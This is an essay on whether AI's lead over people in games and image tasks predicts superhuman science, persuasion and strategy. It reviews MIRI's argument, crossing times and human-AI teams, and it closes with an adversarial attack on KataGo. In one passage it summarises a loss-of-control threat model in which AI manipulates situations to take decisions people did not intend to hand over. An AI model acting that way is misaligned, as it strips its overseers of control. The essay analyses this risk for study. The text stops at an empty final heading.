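# Why AI tends to surpass people at automated cognitive tasks, and whether this extends to science, persuasion and strategy

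## The argument and its premises

Computers play chess, Go and poker better than any person, and they predict the shapes of proteins more accurately than human specialists. In each of these tasks, early programs were poor, but later ones caught up with skilled people and then surpassed them. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) infer from this record that machines will also overtake people at scientific research, persuasion and strategy, where much more is at stake. Others accept the record but reject the inference, some because they think games are a special case, and some because they think skilled people already do about as well at certain tasks as anyone or anything could.

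*The Problem*, a 2025 essay by Rob Bensinger and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a compact version of the inference. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects human extinction if anyone uses present methods to build AI far smarter than people. Bensinger and his colleagues observe that once people learn how to automate a computational task, computers generally do it far better and far faster than humans. They think it would be "incredibly strange" if this held for every skill that AI already has but failed for new science and engineering.

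Spelled out, the inference has five premises and a conclusion:

1. On the tasks that people automated, machines passed the best people quickly.
2. Machines then stayed ahead.
3. The causes are general and not peculiar to those tasks.
4. The best human performance is not close to the task limit, which is the best performance that any system could reach with the information available.
5. Science, persuasion and strategy resemble the earlier tasks in the respects that matter.

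Therefore machines will surpass people at science, persuasion and strategy too.

The historical claims (1 and 2) are the easiest to check, because readers can look up match results and test scores. Projecting that record forward depends on the claim about causes (3). If machines won at chess only because chess favours whoever can search millions of positions a second, we could infer very little about drug discovery from their wins. MIRI points instead to causes such as faster hardware and larger memory, which would help with almost any task.

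The argument also needs a claim about limits (4), because some tasks leave no room to surpass people. Nobody can call fair coin tosses correctly more than half the time in the long run, and a computer can't either. If elections were nearly that random, given what anyone can know beforehand, a machine could match the best human forecasters but not beat them. The claim of resemblance (5) has to account for differences between fields. Chess has exact rules and a clear result at the end of every game, and a program can play against itself millions of times. Anyone who extends the argument to a field without these features has to show that their absence doesn't matter, or that something else can take their place.

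The argument is inductive, so all five premises could be true and the conclusion still false. A task also enters the record only after somebody has automated it, so the premises support only a conditional claim, that if people manage to automate science from start to finish, machines will come to do it better than the best scientists. Concluding that machines will do so requires the further assumption that this automation will happen. MIRI defends that assumption separately, by pointing to recent progress in machine learning.

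The word "quickly", on the other hand, could be removed from the first premise without weakening the conclusion. A program that takes forty years to improve from the level of an ordinary club player to that of the champion still passes the champion. Speed does affect what people can do in the meantime. If machines spend several years at roughly the level of human experts, people can study them, put them to work and see what is coming, none of which is possible if machines skip that stage.

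### Who makes the argument, and why these three fields

MIRI makes the argument most emphatically, but many others make similar ones. An article in Skeptic draws a similar lesson from arithmetic and Go. Conn (2015), in *The Superintelligence Control Problem*, quotes Daniel Dewey, who thinks that human brains, and whole societies of them, are probably far from the limits set by physics and computational complexity. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, which draws on research into human expertise, grants that prediction has real limits but concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. The main critics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology* for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They accept the chess result and expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely,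 but they deny that many real-world tasks leave as much room to outperform people as chess did. Their essay drew several replies, including *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario *AI 2027*, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026).

Being surpassed in science would matter more than being surpassed at chess, because technology decides conflicts. MIRI compares people facing a scientifically superior machine to an 11th-century army facing a 21st-century one. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) sets out the worry about strategy most clearly. If machines become much better than people at making decisions, people will hand most decisions over to them wherever competence matters. Machines with better judgment could also manipulate situations to make decisions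 nobody meant to give them. As a result, people would lose control of the future. Persuasion affects whether people could keep such systems in check at all, and the critics agree that it is important. Narayanan and Kapoor think advanced AI will be much easier to control if fears of superhuman persuasion turn out to be unfounded.

### Four terms

An *automated task* is one that has a stated measure of success and that a machine can carry out from start to finish without human help. Chess qualifies. Chemistry does not qualify merely because a program suggests experiments to a chemist, who then picks one and runs it. Requiring a measure of success also excludes many tasks. In an example from Narayanan and Kapoor, sorting legal requests by area of law has clear right answers, but preparing a legal filing does not, because reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy.

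The *human range* is the span of performance on a task from a beginner to the best person alive. The wider it is, the longer a steadily improving machine would spend inside it. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* describes a long-running dispute about its width. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, imagines a single scale of intelligence that runs from a mouse through a chimpanzee and an average person to Einstein. He argues that the distance between the average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the distance between the mouse and the chimpanzee, so a machine might cross it almost overnight. Katja Grace of AI Impacts looked at individual tasks and found that programs had often needed decades to get from mediocre to the best. The definition above follows Grace in taking one task at a time, because people can measure performance at chess but have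 no agreed scale that covers both a mouse and Einstein.

A machine can perform in the middle of the human range overall without having the same strengths and weaknesses as an average person. Slate Star Codex gives the example of the self-driving cars of the 2010s, which reacted in a split second and never got lost but coped badly with ice or animals running into the road. They were far better than people at some parts of driving and far worse at others, so their overall ability was somewhere in between.

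An *expert baseline* is the measured performance of skilled people, used as a standard for judging a machine. It is easy to read too much into one. In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and the reported human error rate was 5.1%. In February 2015, a Microsoft system became the first to beat that figure, with an error rate of 4.94%. But the 5.1% came from one person, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who labelled 1,500 of the test images. A second person, who labelled a smaller sample, got about 12% wrong. Neither figure shows how well the best person alive would have done after a year of practice. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a survey of how machines compare with people in five areas, counts 5.1% as *average* human performance and reserves "superhuman" for a program with half that error. The choice of baseline can also leave part of the human range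 unmeasured. Developers tested poker programs almost entirely against professionals and other programs, so there is little evidence of how the early ones would have done against ordinary players.

*Superhuman* means better than the best individual people on a stated measure under stated conditions. The measure matters because people and programs can make different kinds of mistakes. The Microsoft researchers found that people mostly went wrong over fine distinctions, such as breeds of dog, or overlooked a category because they didn't know it existed, while their program went wrong where a picture called for context or abstract understanding. Somebody who wanted a machine to name dog breeds would therefore draw different conclusions from the same score than somebody who wanted one to make sense of a street scene. Conditions can also affect the result, since a short time limit, for instance,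 favours whichever side works faster.

### Measuring a lead: the Elo rating

Games offer an unusually clean way to say how far ahead one player is. The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives every player a number and adjusts it after each game, up if the player did better than the ratings predicted and down if worse. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

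expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. With equal ratings, *d* is 0 and the formula gives ½. For larger leads it works out as follows:

| Lead (d) | 10^(−d/400) | Expected score | Points from 100 games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10^(−0.25) ≈ 0.562 | 1/1.562 ≈ 0.64 | about 64 |
| 400 | 10^(−1) = 0.1 | 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 | about 91 |
| 800 | 10^(−2) = 0.01 | 1/1.01 ≈ 0.99 | about 99 |

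A player with a lead of 100 rating points has a clear edge, but the weaker player still scores often. With a lead of 800, the weaker player almost never scores. By the same formula, a player with a lead of d rating points scores 10^(d/400) points for every point the weaker one scores, so each further 400 points of lead multiplies this ratio by ten. The model can therefore estimate a result between players who have never met. If A leads B by 400 and B leads C by 400, then A should score about 100 points for every point C scores against A.

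The expected score counts draws as well as wins, so it can differ from the probability of winning. A player with a 400-point lead might win 91 games in a hundred and lose 9, or might win 82, draw 18 and lose none, and the rating does not distinguish the two. If a program is rated 800 points above the world champion, there was at least that much headroom (the distance between the best human performance and the task limit), but the rating does not show how much remains above the program. Science has no such rating, because two scientists, such as two chemists, seldom work on the same problem under the same rules. Comparisons there have to rely on things like test questions and the judgment of other experts.

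### Better than whom?

People who debate whether AI is "better than humans" often have different humans in mind. At least four comparisons need to be kept separate.

The *average person* is usually the easiest standard to beat. Beating it may mean very little on a specialised task, which the average person has never tried to learn. It can still matter a great deal to employers, who mostly hire people of ordinary skill.

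The five premises and the word "superhuman" both refer to the *best individual*. Chess has a world champion, which makes the comparison straightforward. In persuasion or forecasting, somebody first has to find the best people, and a claim to have beaten them is only as reliable as that search. The AI Futures Project stresses that the most skilled person in a village of 100 will lose to the most skilled in a city of a million, who will lose to the most skilled in the world. It concludes that no field has a single "human level".

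A machine can also be compared with a *team or institution*. It could outdo every individual chemist and still fall short of a good laboratory, where people divide the work and catch one another's mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, "particularly teams of humans" and especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. But machines could also work in teams. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the hypothetical example of a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann working together at machine speed. A result at this level means little unless we know how many people and copies took part, and how much time and money each side had.

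The comparison between AI and *people who use AI* is the most problematic. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is "approximately true by construction", since any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the team. The objection seems half right. A person who accepts every suggestion scores what the AI would have scored alone, so a human-AI team can always tie. But whether the team does *better* than the AI alone is a factual question, and the answer can be no, because a person who overrules good suggestions lowers the score. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

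## How quickly machines crossed the human range

AI Impacts' 2020 case studies remain the most useful record of how long machines took to overtake people. For each task, the researchers looked for the year of the first attempt, the year a program first matched a human beginner, and the year a program first outperformed the best people. The gaps between these dates show how long machines spent below the human range and how long they spent inside it. The dates are the method's weakness, because few people kept careful records of how well early programs played.

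### From beginner to champion

Chess took the longest to cross the human range, at about 49 years according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). That period starts in 1957 with the first complete chess program, which the roboticist Hans Moravec later placed at around 800 Elo points, a beginner's rating, without giving a source. It ends in 2006, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated the program Rybka at 2902. That was above Garry Kasparov's 2851, the highest human rating at the time, and above the 2882 that Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. People more often cite 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion, in a match. Using that date would shorten the crossing to 40 years, but AI Impacts points out that winning one match did not make Deep Blue the stronger player overall.

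In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) finds that AI took more than 30 years to cross the human range in Go. Programs were already better than human beginners by 1987, but the date they reached that level is unknown. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, won a three-game match against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world. Three games are too few to establish who was stronger, so Grace also uses a later result. A new version revealed in October 2017 beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, which by the Elo formula is a lead of about 363 points. The new version was therefore stronger than Ke Jie unless the May version was at least 363 points weaker than him. A player that much weaker would win about 11 games in 100 against him, and a three-game match about once in thirty attempts.

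In English draughts (checkers), AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) estimates that AI took about 38 years, and at least 33, to cross that range. The program Arthur Samuel showed on television in 1956 probably played at beginner level or better. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and took the title when Tinsley withdrew with pancreatic cancer. So Chinook was about as good as the best human player that year, but it had not shown that it was better. AI Impacts took most of these dates from Wikipedia, found contradictions there, and calls its data somewhat unreliable.

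The evidence is weakest for StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time and can't see everything the opponent does. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimates that AI took about 21 years to cross the human range. The count starts in 1998, and the claim that programs could already beat beginners then rests on private conversations with people who write such programs. It ends in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional who had apparently finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. But the 1998 date is for the original game, and AlphaStar played StarCraft II, which came out in 2010. Counting from 2010 gives eight years.

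AlphaStar was not clearly superhuman either. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, it placed in the top 0.15% of 90,000 European players in 2019, so a hundred or so people could still have ranked above it. Many observers also complained that it won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any human. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks this complaint is mostly correct.

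ImageNet, the contest in sorting photographs, is the outlier. For *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI Impacts had five untrained people try the task, with five guesses per picture. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The first contest entry to beat that median was AlexNet in 2012, with an error rate of 15.3%. Three years later, in 2015, Microsoft's programs had passed the 5.1% error rate of the best trained person on record. Five acquaintances are a poor sample, but different thresholds give a similar result. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* puts beginner level at roughly twice the 5.1% error rate and, with its stricter bar for "superhuman", gets four years, from 2013 to 2017.

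Two further cases cover only the upper part of the human range. In limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, the same survey puts 18 years between Loki, which played better than average in 1997, and Cepheus, which was unbeatable in 2015. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* covers an eye disease that doctors diagnose from images of the back of the eye. A 1996 program caught 88.4% of cases and correctly cleared 83.5% of healthy eyes, while individual eye doctors averaged 82% and 95%. Google's 2016 program achieved 97.5% and 93.4%. Johnson gives the interval as "about ten years", although the dates are twenty years apart.

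| Task | From first attempt to the starting level | Starting level | Finishing level | Years between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | about 0 years | beginner, 1957 | superhuman, 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | under 19 years | beginner, before 1987 | superhuman, 2017 | over 30 |
| Draughts | about 4 years, under 10 | beginner, about 1956 | level with the champion, 1994 | about 38 |
| StarCraft | about 0 years | beginner, 1998 | high professional, 2018 | about 21 |
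| ImageNet | over 14 years | untrained person, 2012 | trained person, 2015 | 3 |
| Limit hold'em | over 14 years | above average, 1997 | unbeatable, 2015 | 18 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | about 0 years | just below expert, 1996 | expert, 2016 | about 20 |

### When the clock starts

The time machines took to cross the human range in these games depends heavily on where the measurement starts. These figures make the crossing look slow, but the ones for chess, Go, draughts and StarCraft measure from beginner level.

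Suppose we count from when chess programs reached professional level, a rating of about 2200. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2020) begins its history of home-computer programs with one that the Swedish association rated at 1631 in 1984. If ratings rose in a straight line from there to Rybka's 2902 in 2006, they gained about 58 points a year and passed 2200 around 1994, about 12 years before Rybka's rating. Special-purpose machines such as Deep Blue were ahead of home computers, so both dates could be earlier, but the interval would still be on the order of a decade.

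In Go, the last stage of crossing the human range took months. Slate Star Codex recounts that the best program of 1997 needed a head start of 11 stones to beat an 11-year-old, and that as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional on even terms. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. Programs therefore beat the best player six months after September 2015 if Lee counts as the best, or 20 months after if only Ke Jie does. The last stage was also fairly short in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* estimates that programs took two or three years to get from the level of weaker champions to beating Ken Jennings in 2011.

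A third possibility is to start counting from the first use of the method that eventually won. This makes almost no difference in chess, because programs had worked much like Deep Blue since the 1950s, looking ahead through possible moves and scoring the resulting positions with rules written by experts. AlphaGo combined this kind of search with deep neural networks that had learned from examples which moves look promising. Researchers published work on judging Go moves with such networks in 2015, so the new method beat the best players within about two years.

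The shortest times come from AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which started with only the rules and random moves and improved by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and the best program in shogi (Japanese chess) in under two. In Go, it was first reported to have overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after eight hours, but Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) gave the time as 30 hours in *AlphaZero*. The full training runs lasted about nine hours for chess and 13 days for Go.

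| Clock starts at | Chess | Go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner level | about 49 years | over 30 years |
| Professional level | about 12 years | 6 to 20 months |
| First use of the method that beat the champion | about 40 years | about 2 years |
| Start of AlphaZero's training | under 4 hours | under 30 hours |

The last row gives upper limits on how long AlphaZero took to cross the human range, because Stockfish and AlphaGo were already better than any person when it caught up with them. In chess, it went from novice level to Magnus Carlsen's in less than four hours.

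But the hours of training also understate the work involved. AlphaZero generated its practice games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, and a single chip would have needed more than two years to generate as many. By the time it passed Stockfish, it had trained on about 1.2 billion board positions. The hours also exclude the research that produced the method. Silver and colleagues cite attempts to make programs learn chess that go back to the 1990s.

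The warning people get is best measured from when machines reach professional level, because that is when experts start to lose and everyone else starts to pay attention. By that measure, people had about a decade of warning in chess and less than two years in Go. AlphaZero's hours of training show only that, in these games, a machine with a working method and enough hardware met no obstacle at the human level.

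### How wide is the human range?

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky argues that AI should cross the human range quickly because human brains differ so little in design. Einstein and a "village idiot" both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had some minor genetic tweaks, but a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from either of theirs. If progress in AI means covering the distance between designs, the stretch from the village idiot to Einstein should be short. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed when he saw Yudkowsky's diagram of this scale in 2006, saying that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

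If Yudkowsky is right, machines should spend most of their history below beginner level and very little of it between beginner and champion. ImageNet fits this pattern, with over 14 years below the human range and three within it. Chess looks like the reverse, since programs played at beginner level almost as soon as they could play, then took half a century to reach champion level.

Grace made this reply in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) and added that backgammon took about two decades. She also argued that a machine combining many narrow skills, each crossing the human range gradually and at its own time, would probably not improve much faster overall. Later figures from AI Impacts support her view. Chess programs gained about 43 Elo points a year while crossing the human range and about 47 a year in the next 14 years, so their rate of improvement changed little after they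 passed the human champion.

Grace did give reasons why general AI might behave differently, and one of them involves a rough calculation. Doubling the hardware of a chess program adds only 30 to 60 Elo points. To estimate what doubling a human brain would add, she starts from the fact that brain size varies between people with a standard deviation of about 10%, so that a doubling amounts to about seven standard deviations. Brain size has a correlation of roughly one third with intelligence, which turns seven standard deviations of size into about two of intelligence. If intelligence accounts for about half of the differences in chess performance, and one standard deviation of chess performance is about 300 points, the gain is

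2 × ½ × 300 = 300 points per doubling.

At that rate, crossing the 2,000 points between a beginner and a champion would take about seven doublings, compared with 33 to 67 for a chess program that relied on hardware alone. Grace calls each of the correlations problematic, and a correlation among existing people may not hold for a brain twice the size. Still, the estimate shows how a machine that worked more like a brain could cross the human range much faster than chess programs did.

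Chess may also be the wrong test of Yudkowsky's claim. A commenter on Grace's essay pointed out that a champion differs from a beginner in training as well as in general intelligence, and that training might explain most of the gap. The 2,000 points could then mostly measure thousands of hours of practice rather than the difference between two brains. AI Impacts concedes that general intelligence may behave differently from board games because training matters less. This seems to me the best defence of Yudkowsky's view, but it narrows his claim. If he means untrained ability, the claim can't be used to predict how long a machine will take to get from the level of a mediocre chemist to that of a great one, since great chemists have trained too.

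Similar designs can perform very differently if something in one of them is broken, which is a problem for the argument from similar brains. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* notes that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one. AI passed the level of a dead human years ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it would soon pass living ones.

Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, tried in 2017 to reconcile Yudkowsky's intuition with Grace's data, and weighed several explanations:

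- *Harmful mutations.* Every generation brings new mutations that make brains work worse, and natural selection removes them only gradually. People would therefore differ a lot in ability however easy or hard it was to design a better brain. Alexander usually likes this kind of explanation, but he thinks it leaves the main puzzle untouched, which is why the gap between an average person and Einstein should look large next to the gap between a mouse and an average person.
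- *Brains built for other things.* A child whose powerful computer runs only the game Minecraft could build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it would be pitifully slow. People may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, so that weak players are close to the worst play possible and strong ones have found a way to use more of the brain. Alexander's objection is driving, which ought to suit our brains well and where, in 2017, programs had still stalled between the worst and the best human drivers.
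- *Uneven abilities.* As with self-driving cars, a program's strengths and weaknesses may simply average out to a middling score. Alexander accepts that this happens but finds it surprising that the average should land inside the human range so often.
- *A range that really is wide.* If a mouse scored 10 on some scale, a chimpanzee 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200, then most of the climb would lie within the human range. Alexander thinks this fits all the data, though he finds it hard to believe.

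The second explanation fits the cases in the table best. Everyone has had constant practice at recognising objects, so even untrained people got 81% of the ImageNet pictures right. The gap between them and the trained expert was small, and programs crossed it in three years. People start chess and Go with no practice, so the human range in those games extends down to almost no skill. Driving fits this explanation less well, but it is a poor example of pure perception because drivers also have to learn rules and anticipate other people.

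The evidence that the human range is wide is weaker. Alexander compares brain volumes, which ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres among 46 men. That spread is 450, while the gap between the smallest of the men and a chimpanzee is at least 550. He treats the two as about equal by making some allowance for chimpanzees' smaller bodies. He also notes that if evolution made people so much more intelligent than chimpanzees in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, and progress after that point could be much faster than it was in chess.

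### Have general-purpose models sped things up?

The programs described so far were all specialists. Even AlphaZero, which used one algorithm for three games, needed a separately trained copy for each. A single large model from 2025 or 2026 can handle many tasks, and these models' scores on new tests have risen faster than programs improved at any board game before AlphaGo.

On the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, AI models went from scoring almost nothing to scoring well above the average person within 14 months. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, measured OpenAI's o3 at 3.0% in May 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, at 92.5% in July 2026. When ARC Prize tried the puzzles on more than 400 people, the average participant solved about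 60%.

It is harder to say whether models passed the *best* person. ARC Prize credits its human panel with 100% because at least two people solved each puzzle, but these could be different people each time, so possibly no one solved them all. The figures therefore show that models passed the middle of the human range, but not when, or whether, they reached the top.

The choice of starting date also makes the models' progress look faster. ARC Prize deliberately picked puzzles that people could solve and models at the time could not, so the scores had to start near zero. Counting from 2019, when the AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of the test, gives about seven years instead of 14 months. Developers can also train general-purpose models on similar puzzles, which may explain some of the rise in scores.

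Even seven years is short compared with chess, but ImageNet took three years and the last stage of Go took months, both before general-purpose models existed. So one test can't establish that crossings are getting faster, especially when the human figures leave out the best individuals. I think crossings probably have become faster, mainly because developers no longer have to start from scratch on each task. A model that already has most of the skills a new test requires can skip the decades that chess programs took to get from beginner to master, so people may not see a slow early stage.

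## Whether the lead is permanent

The second premise is that machines stay ahead once they have passed the best people. This could mean that people never again win on average, that they can no longer improve the machine's play, or that nobody can find a way to beat it. One of these can be true without the others. In chess, people had stopped winning matches by about 2006, but for some years afterwards a person with a computer may have been slightly better than a computer alone. In Go, programs that could beat any professional in normal play were still losing in 2024 to opponents who knew a particular trap.

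### The gap in playing strength

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by only 3½ to 2½ in 1997, a score that corresponds to a lead of about 58 Elo points. In 2002 and 2003, top players still drew three matches against programs running on commercially available computers. Programs then won clearly in 2005 and again in 2006, when the loser was Vladimir Kramnik, the reigning world champion. No major match has taken place since.

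Rybka's rating in 2006 was 51 points above the best human rating. AI Impacts' figure of 47 points a year implies that programs gained roughly another 650 points by 2020, while the highest human rating rose by 31. That would make the lead about 680 points, and the best human player would then score about 2 points in 100 games.

That figure is inexact because ratings come from games within a pool of players, and people and programs now play in separate pools. For example, SCCT's engine-only list fixed one program, Stockfish 11, at 3550 and calculated the other ratings from 4,930 games between programs. If SCCT had fixed Stockfish 11 at 3000, every difference on the list would be the same, but the program's apparent lead over Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882 would shrink from 668 points to 118. A program that gains 100 points against other programs also may not gain 100 against people. These doubts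 affect the size of the lead much more than its existence. Even if the true lead were 340 points rather than 680, the best person would score only about 12 points in 100 games.

### Human-computer chess teams

A year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov tried a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer during the game. He played the first such match in June 1998 in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. They drew 3–3 and, according to The Independent, Kasparov won a fast play-off game without computers. A year later, Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 in the same format. Because both sides in these matches were a person with a computer, the results can't show whether such a team was better than a computer alone.

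The "freestyle" tournaments that began in 2005 came closer to testing this, because entrants could use any mixture of people and programs. Two amateurs with three computers won the first of eight events, beating teams of strong grandmasters (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005). Their US ratings were 1685 and 1398, more than a thousand points below the best players. The result suggests that skill at running the computers mattered, but also that a grandmaster's knowledge of chess already added rather little, though people often cite it as proof of how much humans can add to machines. The winner of the second event, Zor_champ, used Hydra, a program that ran on special multiprocessor hardware.

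*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares the quality of the moves instead of the results. It used Stockfish 4, a 2013 program, to judge 850 performances by freestyle entrants and about as many by computers playing alone between 2005 and 2008. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often the moves matched Stockfish's choice, but slightly less than half of the top places when they were ranked by average error size. The computers with the smallest average errors came from test matches with longer thinking times, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the teams. Still, it doesn't show a clear advantage for human-computer teams, even in the years when people were most enthusiastic about them.

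The most direct evidence comes from a chess tournament with 30 entrants, which Nickel (2014) described in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* after 18 of its 29 rounds. In 96 games against programs running on their own, teams had won 24, lost 13 and drawn 59, a lead of 40 points by the Elo formula. But the teams had played White, who moves first, in 54 of those games, and they scored about 65% with White and 44% with Black. With an equal number of games as each colour, their lead would have been about 30 points, which could easily be luck over 96 games. A private program on powerful hardware played 30 of the games and broke even, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws. A team also finished first in the tournament, a victory that *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014) credits to Anson Williams of England and his helpers.

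By then, people mostly contributed by managing the programs. They chose openings, decided how long to spend on a position, and compared programs that disagreed. One game from the tournament shows how this could help. Erdogan Günes trusted programs that rated his position as a draw, and missed a winning queen move. His opponent noticed the move because a different program, Komodo, was analysing the position on his screen.

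Nickel also notes that people make mistakes and take time to operate the software, while a program running alone can calculate throughout its opponent's turn. This qualifies the earlier point that a team can always tie with the machine by accepting its suggestions, because in a timed game a person who accepts them all can still lose by passing them on too slowly.

The date when people stopped helping is disputed, partly because there were few tournaments. The economist Tyler Cowen was among those who said in 2013 that any major advantage for the teams was already hard to see, but Kasparov insisted in 2017 that a team with a good operator could beat the best computers. In that year's Ultimate Challenge, another freestyle tournament, a program running alone came first and the best team came third. The date is therefore most likely between 2014 and 2017, though 2014 is based on a lead that might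 have been luck and 2017 on one event.

Cowen returned to the subject in *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024). A "centaur" is a human-computer team. He writes that the best programs now differ enough in style for the choice between them to matter again, but that a program makes this choice instead of a person. His example is a system that combined up to ten AI players trained for different strategies, starting with AlphaZero, and played better than AlphaZero alone.

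*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reports a prediction by the writer Gwern that no useful combination of human and machine will last more than ten years. In chess, the useful period was 16 to 19 years if it began with Kasparov's experiment, or 8 to 11 if it began when programs passed the best people in 2006. A commenter objected that chess has few options and hides no information, so it is hard to generalise from it to other work. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have used chess to promote human-machine teams in general. That seems right, so chess can't settle for either side whether such teams will stay useful in other work.

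### Teams outside chess

For other kinds of work, the broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. The researchers registered their plan before the analysis, which made it harder to choose a method that would give a striking answer. On average, teams of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

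Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70% of cases correctly, a program 90%, and the doctor with the program 85%. The doctor has improved a great deal, but the team counts as a loss because the program would have done better alone. So the finding is compatible with AI being very useful to the people who use it, but it weighs against the common assumption that adding a person to a good program improves the results.

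Results also varied by task. Teams did worse when they had to make decisions, and MIT Sloan, the business school where the researchers work, reports that they did better at creative tasks. Teams also gained when the person was already better than the AI, and lost when the AI was better. One explanation is that a person who is worse than a program at making a decision often can't tell when to overrule it. With a piece of writing, the two can divide the work, and the person can keep the good parts of a draft and replace the rest.

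If the AI's relative skill decides whether a team gains from combining people and AI, tasks where teams gain should become tasks where they don't as AI improves, as happened in chess. The experiments can't show how quickly, because they all date from before July 2023 and used weaker AI systems than today's. They also provide little evidence about the best people or about teams with years of practice, like those in freestyle chess. In a more recent case, human input made forecasts about business ventures worse.

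### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

A machine can be far stronger than any person on average and still have a weakness that lets people beat it repeatedly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues found such a weakness in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program solely to beat it.

This attacker could only make legal moves, but it had a fixed copy of KataGo to practise against. For any position, it could get the copy's move preferences, but it had no access to the copy's internal workings. The attacker started with no knowledge of Go and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version. When the attacker was winning often enough, they switched to a stronger version, and later they increased how far ahead KataGo searched.

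The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Repeating the training against this patched version produced a much more serious attack. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. It often detects the danger only one move before the capture, when it's too late.

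The attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo at 4,096 "visits" per move. Visits measure how much a program searches before it moves, and at this level KataGo is much stronger than the best people. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

The attacker is nevertheless a bad Go player. Human amateurs beat it, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats them. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle, because they put all players on a single scale. On that scale, the attacker's 97.3% score against KataGo implies that it is about 620 points stronger. KataGo is hundreds of points stronger than an amateur, so the attacker should hardly ever lose to one. Ratings from ordinary games would not reveal the cycle, because ordinary opponents don't play like the attacker.

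A person can also use the attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, an expert Go player and one of the paper's authors, learned it by studying the attacker's games. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the method on several other leading Go programs.

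But people didn't find the weakness by themselves. KataGo had been available since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts had used it to practise and analyse games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before their program discovered it.

### Attempts to repair the programs

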